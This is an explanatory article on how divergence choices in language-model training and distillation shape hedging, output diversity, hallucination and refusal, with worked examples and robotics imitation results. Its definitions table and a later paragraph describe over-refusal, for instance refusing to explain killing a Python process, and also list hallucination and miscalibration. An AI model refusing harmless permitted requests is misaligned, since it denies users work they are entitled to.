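# How the choice of divergence affects hedging, diversity and refusal in models trained by imitation

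## Imitation as matching a probability distribution

Imitation learning trains a model to behave as a demonstrator does. The demonstrator may be a person, a body of text or another model. Large language models start out this way, by learning to continue text that people wrote. Training reduces a divergence, a number that measures how far the model's behaviour is from the demonstrator's. Several divergences are in use, and all are zero for a perfect copy, but they rank imperfect copies differently. A model that gives some probability to everything the demonstrator might say scores well on one divergence, while a model that concentrates on a few of those things and rarely says anything else scores well on another. The choice of divergence may therefore affect how much a model hedges, how varied its answers are, how often it makes things up and how often it declines to answer.

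Given the text so far, a language model assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In a simplified example, after "I'd like a cup of", a model might give 0.8 to "tea", 0.2 to "coffee" and 0 to every other token. To write a reply, the software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

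A demonstrator can be described the same way. People don't consult explicit probabilities, but if 800 out of a thousand finish that sentence with "tea", a probability of 0.8 describes them well enough. Here p is the demonstrator's distribution over next tokens and q is the imitator's. Training pulls q towards p in every context, but because the network uses the same weights for all contexts, improving the fit in one can worsen it in another.

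### Pretraining, fine-tuning and distillation

In pretraining, a model reads a very large body of text, and at each position the training software adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same with a smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good replies. In distillation, one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities can train the student on the whole distribution at each position. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that this distribution also includes the teacher's relative preferences among the tokens it did not pick. A developer who has only the teacher's text can fine-tune the student on that. The text is a noisier training signal, but *On-Policy Distillation*,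 a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that it gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution and leads to the same objective.

Pretraining also fits this pattern. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, treat the training text as samples from an implicit teacher whose probabilities are unavailable. Reverse KL averages log(q/p) over the imitator's own outputs, where q is the imitator's probability and p is the teacher's, so it requires a value for p that the text does not supply. Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning are therefore limited to forward KL. Shannon (2020), in *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training*, describes a way around this limit, in which a second network estimates a divergence from samples of both distributions, but standard language-model training does not use it. Developers therefore mostly have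 a choice of divergence when they distil from a teacher whose probabilities they can read.

Developers also choose whose text to train on. Off-policy training uses text from another source, usually the demonstrator. On-policy training uses text the imitator has just written, and the teacher scores each token. Thinking Machines compares off-policy distillation to watching a chess grandmaster, who plays excellent moves in positions a novice will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is more like having the grandmaster grade the novice's own moves.

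The direction of the KL divergence and the source of the text are usually chosen together. Breaking the KL divergence between whole replies into tokens gives an average over the teacher's text for the forward direction and over the student's text for the reverse. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, argue that when the comparison is made token by token, either direction works with either source, which makes four methods. An experiment that compares fine-tuning on teacher text with on-policy distillation, as used by the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, usually changes both the direction and the source, so its result cannot be attributed to the divergence alone.

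### Why ordinary training minimises forward KL

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of −log probability, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A 50–50 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the 80–20 split between tea and coffee has 0.500, and a certain outcome has 0.

The usual training loss is the average of −log q over the tokens that the demonstrator produced. In a large sample, about 80 per cent of the continuations are "tea" and 20 per cent are "coffee", so the loss is about −0.8 log q(tea) − 0.2 log q(coffee), which is the cross-entropy of p and q. The training software can compute this without being given the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, because the frequencies in the data approximate them.

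Forward KL, or KL(p || q), is the average of log(p/q) under the demonstrator. Splitting the logarithm gives

KL(p || q) = Σ p(x) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log q(x) = −H(p) + cross-entropy.

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, goes through the same steps for SFT. The entropy of the data does not depend on the model's weights, so it drops out when one differentiates, and the two losses have the same gradient and the same minimum. In the tea and coffee example:

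| Imitator's probability of "tea" | Cross-entropy (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 0.60 | 0.592 | 0.092 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.640 | 0.140 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.429 |

The two columns differ in every row by 0.500, the demonstrator's entropy. The cross-entropy never reaches zero because even a perfect imitator cannot be certain which drink comes next. The loss rises steeply in the last row, where the imitator nearly rules out something the demonstrator does a fifth of the time.

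### The behaviours in question

Writers on this subject use "hedging" and "refusal" to mean several different things. Most of the examples below use a made-up bridge that opened in 1893.

| Outcome | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional hedging | Probability spread over answers that cannot all be right | Asked three times for the year, the model replies "1893", then "1895", then "1898" |
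| Verbal hedging | Words that express doubt | "Probably 1893, but I'm not certain." |
| Abstention | No answer, for lack of knowledge | "I don't know when it opened." |
| Refusal | No answer, because the answer could do harm | Asked how to blow the bridge up: "I can't help with that." |
| Over-refusal | Refusal of a harmless request that the demonstrator would have answered | Asked how to kill a Python process: "I can't help with killing." |
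| Hallucination | An invented claim in the form of a fact | "It opened in 1911, and the mayor's daughter cut the ribbon." |
| Miscalibration | Confidence that does not match accuracy | "I'm 95% sure it was 1898", from a model that is right half the time when it claims 95% |
| Low diversity | Near-identical outputs where many would do | Ten requests for a poem about the bridge bring ten poems with the same first line |

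Either kind of hedging can occur without the other. A model that picks one of three years at random and states it flatly hedges in its distribution but not in its words. Its reader sees one confident answer and cannot tell that another run might have produced a different one. A model that answers every question with "I'm not sure" hedges in every reply but has almost no entropy. The training loss treats an expression of doubt like any other string of tokens, so the imitator learns to produce it as often as the demonstrator does, if it can. A divergence that reduces spread therefore does not necessarily make a model sound more certain.

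Abstention and refusal look alike, and the literature often groups them together. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as any refusal to answer, from "I don't know" to a refusal over potential harm. It also counts partial cases, such as a reply that says it cannot answer and then guesses. Its framework does separate the reasons for abstaining. Some questions have no answer that anyone could give, some exceed what the model knows, and some conflict with human values. Separate terms are useful here because the causes differ. Whether a request is dangerous depends mostly on the request, while whether a model should say "I don't know" depends on what that model knows, and a demonstrator who knows more will not show it when to say so.

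Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests that look dangerous. The Python example comes from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which describes how stronger safety training can raise refusal rates on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Researchers measure over-refusal with sets of harmless prompts in alarming language, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, both named in *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models. These benchmarks count the harmless requests a model refused, but they do not show whether the demonstrator would have refused them too. A high count could therefore reflect either of two problems: the model faithfully copied an over-cautious demonstrator, or it became more cautious than the demonstrator.

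### When the choice of divergence can matter

If the imitator can reproduce the demonstrator exactly, the choice of divergence does not affect the best possible result. The usual divergences are f-divergences, each built from the ratio of two probabilities and a convex function f. Shannon shows that when f is strictly convex, the divergence is zero if p and q are equal and positive otherwise, so q = p is the only minimum.

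Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, derive the gradients of forward and reverse KL with respect to the logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities. For forward KL, the gradient on the score of token j is q(j) − p(j), which is zero for every token only when the two distributions match. For reverse KL, it is q(j)[log(q(j)/p(j)) − KL(q || p)]. This is zero for every token only if the ratio q/p is the same for all tokens, and because both distributions sum to one, that ratio must be 1. *SelecTKD* (2025) adds that reverse KL is strictly convex in q, so training has no second, worse solution to get stuck in, at least while q can vary freely.

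Once q is close to p, the gradients of the divergences also point in nearly the same direction. Zucchet and Linderman give a short proof for forward and reverse KL. The gradient of forward KL is −Σ p ∇log q, and that of reverse KL is Σ q log(q/p) ∇log q. When q is near p, log(q/p) is approximately 1 − p/q. Substituting this into the reverse KL gradient gives Σ q ∇log q − Σ p ∇log q. The first sum is zero because probabilities always add up to one, leaving the gradient of forward KL. The result holds regardless of who wrote the training text, as long as the source stays fixed during training.

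For other f-divergences, the gradients agree up to a constant factor, the second derivative of f at 1. *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) states that this second derivative must be positive. Total variation, which sums absolute differences in probability, doesn't meet this condition because its f has a corner at 1. The constant is 1 for both KL directions and a quarter for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares p and q with their average. The constant has little practical effect because Adam, a common optimiser, is almost insensitive to the overall scale of the loss.

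If the demonstrator assigns tea a probability of 0.8 and the imitator assigns it 0.79, forward and reverse KL are nearly equal, at 0.000305 and 0.000309. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.000077, about a quarter as large. If the imitator instead assigns tea 0.99, forward KL rises to 0.43 and reverse KL to only 0.18.

"Close" here means that the ratio q/p is near 1 on every token, including the rare ones. Zucchet and Linderman stress this requirement, and a small average divergence does not guarantee it. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the demonstrator gives one of them a probability of one in a million while the imitator gives it one in ten thousand. Both divergences are below 0.0004, which suggests an excellent fit, yet reverse KL is nearly four times forward KL. A vocabulary contains many thousands of rare tokens, so an imitator can be close to its demonstrator on average and the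 two divergences can still train it differently.

Lasting differences between divergences therefore arise only when something prevents a perfect copy, such as the student's lack of capacity. The textbook picture of forward and reverse KL fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, which one curve cannot match. *On LLM Knowledge Distillation*, a post from the ICLR conference's blog track, gives the student two bell curves, and both directions then recover the target, forward KL after about 100 steps and reverse KL after about 350. Real students are often much smaller than their teachers. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports distilling a model of 1.82 billion parameters into one of 546 million. The student's cross-entropy on the data was 2.42 nats with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. That gap is sizeable, but the test favours forward KL because cross-entropy is close to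 what forward KL minimises.

A larger network cannot make up for missing information. Suppose two patients ask a doctor the same question, and the doctor, having read their charts, recommends a different drug to each. An imitator that sees only the question cannot reliably match the right drug to each patient, however many parameters it has. Developers sometimes give the teacher extra information on purpose. In self-distillation, as Song and Zheng describe it, the teacher is a version of the student that has been shown a solution or some feedback, which the student will not normally have once deployed.

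The remaining obstacle is a distant starting point combined with limited training. Wu and colleagues found in toy examples that both KL directions reached the target after 200 epochs, or passes through the data. In the early epochs, forward KL fitted the demonstrator's likely tokens better and reverse KL the unlikely ones. They trained their actual language models for only 10 or 20 epochs. They concluded that the familiar contrast, in which forward KL covers everything and reverse KL picks one peak, does not hold for language models, and that the two differ only in how they reach the target. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) objects that this argument assumes a student with enough capacity and an optimiser that finds the exact minimum, which are conditions that rarely hold. The objection is a good one, because the proof lets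 every score move independently, whereas in a real network a change that helps in one context disturbs others.

Even so, the choice of divergence can matter a great deal when training stops early. The reverse KL gradient has a factor of q(j), so it barely changes the score of a token that the student rarely produces. If the demonstrator says "coffee" a fifth of the time and the student gives it a probability of one in ten thousand, the forward KL gradient on that token's score is about 250 times the reverse KL gradient. Thinking Machines therefore fine-tunes the student on teacher text first, so that it can already produce the tokens it needs when on-policy training with reverse KL begins.

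## The divergences and what each one penalises

Most of the divergences used in imitation learning share one construction. For each possible output x, take the ratio t = p(x)/q(x), the demonstrator's probability over the imitator's. The ratio is 1 where the two agree. It is large where the imitator neglects something the demonstrator does, and close to 0 where the imitator does something the demonstrator almost never does. A function f turns each ratio into a cost, and the f-divergence is the average cost over the imitator's outputs:

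D(p || q) = Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)).

The function f must be convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, and it must be zero at t = 1. *f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) derives from these two conditions that the divergence is never negative. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The average of p/q under the imitator is Σ p(x) = 1, so the divergence is at least f(1) = 0.

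| Divergence | f(t) | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | t log t − t + 1 | Σ p log(p/q) |
| Reverse KL | −log t + t − 1 | Σ q log(q/p) |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ t log t − ½(1 + t) log((1 + t)/2) | ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = ½p + ½q |
| Weighted Jensen-Shannon, with β between 0 and 1 | βt log t − (βt + 1 − β) log(βt + 1 − β) | β Σ p log(p/m) + (1 − β) Σ q log(q/m), where m = βp + (1 − β)q |
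| Total variation | ½∣t − 1∣ | ½ Σ ∣p − q∣ |
| Squared Hellinger | (1 − √t)² | Σ (√p − √q)² |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | Σ (p − q)²/q |

Many authors write the f of forward KL as t log t. Adding any multiple of t − 1 to f leaves the divergence unchanged, because p/q − 1 averages to zero under the imitator. The longer forms in the table give no output a negative penalty, so the penalties for different outputs can be compared.

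Published definitions also differ by constant factors. Sason and Verdú omit the factor of 1/2 from Jensen-Shannon and total variation, which doubles both. These differences make raw values from different papers hard to compare, but they never change which of two imitators scores better.

Swapping p and q in an f-divergence replaces f(t) with t f(1/t). *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (2026) uses this rule to get from one KL direction to the other. Jensen-Shannon, total variation and squared Hellinger are symmetric because the swap leaves them unchanged. Chi-squared, like KL, is asymmetric.

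The weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence interpolates between forward and reverse KL according to a weight β. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) lists it among the f-divergences, and Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues introduced it as an adjustable loss for distillation in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). As β approaches 0, the divergence divided by β approaches forward KL. As β approaches 1, the divergence divided by 1 − β approaches reverse KL. The division is necessary because the undivided divergence approaches zero at both ends.

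### The cost of omitting and the cost of inventing

An imitator can go wrong by omission, giving almost no probability to something the demonstrator does, or by invention, giving probability to something the demonstrator never does. The table shows the penalty for a single output in each case.

| Divergence | Omission: q goes to 0 where p is positive | Invention: p goes to 0 where q is positive |
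|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Unlimited, growing like p log(p/q) | q |
| Reverse KL | p | Unlimited, growing like q log(q/p) |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.347 p | 0.347 q |
| Weighted Jensen-Shannon | β log(1/β) × p | (1 − β) log(1/(1 − β)) × q |
| Total variation | 0.5 p | 0.5 q |
| Squared Hellinger | p | q |
| Chi-squared | Unlimited, growing like p²/q | q |

Forward KL and chi-squared both penalise omission without limit, but chi-squared's penalty grows much faster. If a reply's proper probability is p and the imitator gives it a thousandth of that, the penalty is about 6p under forward KL and about 1,000p under chi-squared. Under the weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence with β = 0.1, the penalty for an omission is about 2.4 times the penalty for an invention of the same size, and with β = 0.9 the ratio is reversed.

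Language models never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so training can approach the infinite values but never reach them. *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) notes that if a fixed teacher gives every token a nonzero probability, reverse KL cannot exceed log(1/p), where p is the probability of the teacher's least likely token. Forward KL has no upper bound, because the student's probabilities can keep falling towards zero.

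*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes forward KL as having no explicit penalty for outputs that the demonstrator would not produce. Forward KL still penalises them indirectly, because any probability the imitator gives them is taken from the demonstrator's real outputs. Suppose an imitator produces such outputs a fraction w of the time and otherwise copies the demonstrator perfectly. Its forward KL is −log(1 − w), which is only 0.69 nats when w is one half, while its reverse KL is infinite for any w above zero.

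The opposite case is an imitator that never invents anything but drops part of the demonstrator's repertoire, keeping the rest in the right proportions. Its reverse KL is −log of the share it kept, which is again 0.69 nats if it drops half. This time the forward KL is infinite.

### Four replies and two imitators

Suppose a request has four possible replies. The demonstrator gives each of the two good ones with probability 0.495 and each of the two bad ones with probability 0.005. Imitator A spreads its probability evenly across all four replies, and imitator B puts nearly all of its probability on one good reply.

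| | Good reply 1 | Good reply 2 | Bad reply 1 | Bad reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Imitator A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Imitator B | 0.985 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

A gives a bad reply half the time. B gives a bad reply 1% of the time, the same rate as the demonstrator, but it almost never gives the second good reply.

| Divergence | Imitator A | Imitator B | Better score |
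|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.64 | 1.93 | A |
| Reverse KL | 1.61 | 0.65 | B |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.193 | 0.201 | A, narrowly |
| Weighted Jensen-Shannon, β = 0.1 | 0.059 | 0.113 | A |
| Weighted Jensen-Shannon, β = 0.9 | 0.104 | 0.061 | B |
| Total variation | 0.49 | 0.49 | Tie |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.451 | 0.484 | A, narrowly |
| Chi-squared | 0.96 | 48.26 | A |

B's forward KL comes mainly from the good reply it neglects, which the demonstrator gives 99 times as often as B does. That reply contributes 0.495 × log 99, or 2.27, and the favoured reply subtracts 0.34. A's reverse KL comes mainly from the two bad replies, which A gives 50 times as often as the demonstrator does. Together they contribute 1.96, and the good replies subtract 0.34.

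Total variation gives A and B the same score because it measures only how much probability is in the wrong place. A has moved 0.49 of the probability from good replies to bad ones, while B has moved the same amount from one good reply to the other. No f-divergence depends on which replies are good. Reverse KL penalises B only lightly because the demonstrator often gives the reply B gives most often, and the same would be true if that reply were a common mistake.

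A third imitator that gives each good reply half the time and never gives a bad one has a reverse KL of only 0.01, far lower than B's. Reverse KL therefore does not inherently favour giving a single reply. It favours B only when the alternative is A, and an imitator with too little capacity or information may face that kind of choice.

### The gradient on each token's score

The scores above rank trained imitators, but training itself depends on gradients. Wu and colleagues give the logit gradients for the two KL directions. These gradients follow from the softmax function, which turns the logits z(j) into probabilities q(j) = exp z(j) / Σ exp z(k). Raising one token's logit raises its probability and lowers all the others. The derivative of log q(i) with respect to z(j) is 1 − q(j) when i and j are the same token, and −q(j) otherwise.

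For forward KL, only the part −Σ p(i) log q(i) depends on the logits. Its derivative with respect to z(j) is

−p(j) + q(j) Σ p(i) = q(j) − p(j).

For reverse KL, the derivative acts on q(i) in two places, outside the logarithm and inside it. The second contribution cancels because the probabilities always add up to one. The first leaves

q(j) [log(q(j)/p(j)) − KL(q || p)].

In *LEAF-OPD*, Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026) examine both gradients as the student's probability q(j) approaches zero for a token j that is likely under the teacher. The forward gradient approaches −p(j), while the reverse gradient approaches zero because its factor q(j) shrinks faster than the logarithm grows. The table gives the gradients for the four-reply example, with one logit per whole reply. A negative value means training raises the logit.

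| Imitator and reply | Forward KL gradient | Reverse KL gradient |
|---|---|---|
| A, each good reply | −0.245 | −0.574 |
| A, each bad reply | +0.245 | +0.574 |
| B, favoured good reply | +0.490 | +0.033 |
| B, neglected good reply | −0.490 | −0.026 |
| B, each bad reply | 0 | −0.003 |

Reverse KL corrects A more than twice as strongly as forward KL does, because A often gives the bad replies. On the reply that B gives too rarely, reverse KL's gradient is about one-nineteenth the size of forward KL's. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) attribute a student's slow learning of new facts partly to this weak gradient on rare tokens.

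Because of the second term in the brackets, reverse KL lowers a token's logit only if the token's log-ratio exceeds the average, KL(q || p). Pang and colleagues point out that the student can therefore give a token far too much probability without training lowering its logit. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.989, 0.01 and 0.001, and the student gives them 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. The student produces the second token five times too often, but it produces the third 900 times too often, which raises the average log-ratio to about 6. The second token's log-ratio is only log 5, or about 1.6, so the first training step raises its logit.

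The same calculation works for any f-divergence with a smooth f. The gradient is q(j) times the amount by which g(t) for token j exceeds the average of g under the imitator, where g(t) = f(t) − t f′(t). For Jensen-Shannon, g(t) is ½ log(2/(1 + t)), so the gradient also shrinks to zero as q(j) does. On B's neglected reply it is −0.010, or −0.042 after multiplying by four to match the scale of the KLs near a perfect fit. For squared Hellinger, the gradient shrinks more slowly, as the square root of q(j). For chi-squared, it grows without limit as q(j) goes to zero, and on B's neglected reply it is −48.8.

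As Agarwal and colleagues say, a small β brings the weighted Jensen-Shannon gradient closer to that of forward KL. But for any fixed β, the approximation fails on sufficiently rare tokens. With β = 0.1, the gradient on B's neglected reply is less than a quarter of the forward KL gradient, even after rescaling.

Forward KL gradients are also bounded, since each component q(j) − p(j) lies between −1 and 1. The reverse KL gradient contains log(q/p), which can become very large when the student assigns high probability to a token to which the teacher assigns almost none. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, predicted from this that reverse KL would be more sensitive to the choice of training text. They tested the prediction by distilling 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning,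 varying the KL direction, the source of the text and the learning rate independently.

Average accuracy stayed between 71 and 73 per cent in every combination with forward KL, but ranged from 35 to 72 per cent with reverse KL. On an arithmetic task, the researchers also varied the text gradually from strongly teacher-like to strongly student-like. Forward KL kept accuracy above 80 per cent throughout, while reverse KL at the lower learning rate did much better on student-like text than on teacher-like text. Reverse KL's results got even worse without gradient clipping, a standard precaution that caps the size of each training step.

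The students in these experiments were small models, and most of their answers were around a hundred tokens long. In a single run on longer mathematical solutions, reverse KL on the student's own text scored highest at the lower learning rate. The evidence that reverse KL is fragile is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is the worse choice when well tuned.

Piskorz and colleagues also instructed a teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained with reverse KL on their own text mostly kept answering in English, while students trained with the other three combinations of text and KL direction switched almost entirely to Spanish. The researchers suggest that once a reply has begun in English, the teacher also assigns reasonable probability to continuing in English, so the student can keep reverse KL low without switching to Spanish. Forward KL on student-written text did transfer the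 Spanish, which fits its stronger effect on tokens the student rarely produces.

### What each one needs from the demonstrator

Forward KL is the only divergence in the table that a developer can minimise directly from samples of the demonstrator's behaviour, because the demonstrator's entropy is a constant that can be left out of the loss. The remaining loss is based on the log score, which is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule grades a forecast after the outcome is known, and it is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. According to *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014), when there are more than two possible outcomes, the log score is essentially the only proper rule that uses just the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A developer could also train on samples with other proper rules, such as squared error, but these need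 the imitator's probabilities for all the other outcomes too, and squared error corresponds to Σ (p − q)², which is not an f-divergence.

Training with reverse KL needs the teacher's probability only for each token the student draws from its own distribution. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) shows that log(q/p) for the drawn token, multiplied by the gradient of log q, estimates the reverse KL gradient correctly on average. The estimate is noisy, and it includes rare tokens only when the student draws them. For example, Imitator B would produce its neglected good reply about once in 200 attempts.

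Forward KL can also be estimated from the student's own tokens, but each token then needs a weight of p/q because it was drawn from q rather than p. *D²-OPD* (2026) warns that these weights can be large and the estimates highly variable. For B, one draw in 200 would have a weight of 99, and most of the others would have a weight of about a half.

A developer who can read the teacher's whole next-token distribution avoids this sampling noise, because any divergence in the table can then be computed exactly at each position, whoever wrote the preceding text. This takes a lot of memory, since vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens. *D²-OPD* keeps only the teacher's K most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Forward KL is then the sum of two terms. The first is −log of the student's total probability on the listed tokens, which moves the student's probability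 onto the list. The second is the forward KL within the list, which sets the proportions among those tokens.

When only samples from both sides are available, the remaining divergences require a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the demonstrator's outputs from the imitator's. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) explains how the discriminator recovers the missing ratio. It trains on equal numbers of outputs from each side and learns to estimate the probability that a given output came from the demonstrator. A perfect discriminator's estimate is p/(p + q), which is equivalent to odds of p/q. For B's neglected good reply, the estimate would be 0.495/0.500, or 99 per cent, which is odds of 99 to 1.

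The *f-GAN* (2016) method extends this to the whole family. It rests on a lower bound, which Ke and colleagues derive for imitation learning:

D(p || q) ≥ average of T(x) over the demonstrator's outputs − average of f\*(T(x)) over the imitator's outputs.

Here T is the discriminator's output and f\* is the convex conjugate of f, the largest value of ut − f(u) over all u. Both averages can be estimated from samples alone. The discriminator is trained to raise the bound until it matches the divergence, while the imitator is trained to lower it. This training is hard to stabilise. Arenz and Neumann note that the ratio is difficult to estimate for outputs that are rare in both distributions, and that the discriminator's estimates can become outdated as soon as the imitator changes.

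### Behaviour cloning, GAIL and AIRL

Robotics researchers had worked with several of these divergences before language-model developers took them up. In their setting, a policy observes a state, such as the position of a robot's joints, and chooses an action. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, placed the main methods in one table, the core of which is:

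| Method | Divergence | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Forward KL | Actions, in states the expert visited |
| DAgger | Forward KL | Actions, in states collected from the expert and earlier versions of the learner |
| GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) | Jensen-Shannon, with a bonus for entropy | Combinations of state and action |
| AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) | Reverse KL | Combinations of state and action |

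Behaviour cloning is the counterpart of supervised fine-tuning. DAgger collects the actions the expert would have taken in the situations the learner got into. GAIL and AIRL train a discriminator on state-action pairs and use its output as a reward, so they reward the policy for reaching the states the expert reaches as well as for acting like the expert in them.

Some of these classifications are not settled. Ke and colleagues put DAgger under total variation, based on an inequality that bounds total variation by KL. The original justification for AIRL used forward KL, but Arenz and Neumann show that AIRL's gradient matches the forward KL gradient only when the policy already matches the expert perfectly, the one case where the choice of divergence makes no difference.

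GAIL and AIRL had beaten behaviour cloning by wide margins when demonstrations were few, and Ghasemipour and colleagues wanted to know why. The adversarial methods differ from behaviour cloning in two ways at once: they match states, and they use divergences that are more mode-seeking. To separate the two, the researchers built FAIRL, a version of AIRL that targets forward KL. They trained the methods on four simulated robots with 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations. The average rewards with 4 demonstrations, when each policy always took its preferred action, were:

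| Robot | Behaviour cloning (forward KL) | AIRL (reverse KL) | FAIRL (forward KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |

FAIRL performs far better than behaviour cloning, even though both use the same KL direction. It performs about as well as AIRL, which uses the opposite direction. The researchers concluded that the gain over behaviour cloning came mainly from matching the expert's states, not from the direction of the KL.

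FAIRL is an awkward substitute for forward KL, however. Its expected reward equals minus the forward KL, up to a constant factor, but its reward for an individual action is −(p/q) log(p/q). In the four-reply example, FAIRL would give B's neglected good reply a reward of about −455, whereas AIRL would give it +4.6. A learning step that treated FAIRL's reward as fixed would make that reply even rarer, while the forward KL gradient would make it more common. Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed the reward's odd shape and interpreted it as making the model cover the expert's behaviour from the outside inwards.

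Their conclusion rests on DAgger as well as FAIRL. DAgger uses ordinary forward KL on actions and differs from behaviour cloning in the states on which the learner trains. With 32 demonstrations, its results were similar to those of AIRL and FAIRL.

The experiments did not settle whether mode-seeking divergences also help. Ghasemipour and colleagues wrote that a proper test would need experts who do the same task in several distinct ways, such as the drivers in Ke and colleagues' work, who sometimes pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right.

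## When the imitator is too small to copy the demonstrator

The textbook example of how the two KL directions differ fits a single normal distribution (a bell curve) to a target with two peaks. Suppose the demonstrator draws numbers from an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred at −3 and 3, each with variance 1. The imitator is a single normal distribution, and training can change only its mean and variance.

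Forward KL has an exact solution. Its loss is the average of −log q over the demonstrator's numbers, which for a normal with mean μ and variance σ² is

½ log(2πσ²) + (average of (x − μ)²) / 2σ².

This is smallest when μ and σ² equal the demonstrator's own mean and variance. The mean is 0 and the variance is 10, of which 1 comes from the width of each peak and 9 from the peaks' distance from the mean. The fitted curve is therefore highest at 0, in the gap between the peaks, where its density is about 28 times the demonstrator's. A number drawn from the fitted curve falls between −1 and 1 about 25% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the demonstrator.

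Under reverse KL, the best-fitting normal distribution sits almost exactly on one of the peaks. It leaves out half of what the demonstrator does, so its reverse KL is close to ln 2, or 0.693.

| Fitted normal | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

Even in this example, minimising reverse KL fits the normal to one peak only if the peaks are far enough apart. With peaks at −2 and 2, the demonstrator's density at the midpoint is only about a quarter of its height at the peaks, but a normal centred at 0 with a variance of about 4.2 still has a lower reverse KL (0.23) than a copy of one peak (0.63). As the peaks move apart, the best normal under reverse KL stays centred at 0 until each peak is about 2.8 from 0, and then jumps to one side.

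### Averaging two good routes

In robotics, the gap between the peaks can be a physical obstacle. Ke and colleagues describe a racing driver who steers sometimes left and sometimes right around an obstacle. Behaviour cloning fits a policy whose steering angle follows a normal distribution with a fixed variance. Only the mean can change, so minimising forward KL sets it to the average of the demonstrated angles, and the car drives into the obstacle.

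One test of the idea used a problem with three actions, in which the expert takes a and b equally often and never takes c. The imitator had to be one of three policies: A, which always takes a; B, which always takes b; or M, which takes a and b equally often and c the rest of the time. Forward KL favours M unless M always takes c, because A and B each omit one of the expert's two actions and so have infinite forward KL. Reverse KL favours A or B if M ever takes c. Jensen-Shannon lies in between, and by calculation it switches from favouring M to favouring A or B when M takes c half the time.

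The second test was a three-by-three grid with an undesirable square in the centre and an expert who went round it, sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other. Ke and colleagues enumerated every allowed policy and computed the divergences exactly. The best policy under reverse KL followed one of the expert's routes, while the best under forward KL and Jensen-Shannon went up between the two routes.

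The researchers set up these tests so that no available policy could copy the expert. In the three-action problem, a policy that took a and b half the time each would have been perfect under every divergence if it had been available. Their larger experiments, on simulated walking and running robots, used experts with only one way of doing the task, so they don't show what happens when the imitator can't copy the expert.

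### Whether the picture carries over to tokens

Straight ahead lies between left and right on a steering wheel, but the tokens in a vocabulary have no such arrangement, so an imitator can give "left" and "right" a probability of one half each without giving any to a third token. Wu and colleagues base their objection to the textbook picture on this difference. They argue that the picture requires a single-peaked student distribution and that both teacher and student be continuous. The softmax output of a language model satisfies neither condition.

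This shows that forward KL need not drive a language model towards an average of two good answers. Their broader claim is that neither mode-covering nor mode-seeking appears in language-model distillation. That claim depends instead on their proof that forward and reverse KL have the same optimum.

Wu and colleagues deny the premise that the student lacks capacity. In their proof and toy runs, different contexts never compete for the same weights.

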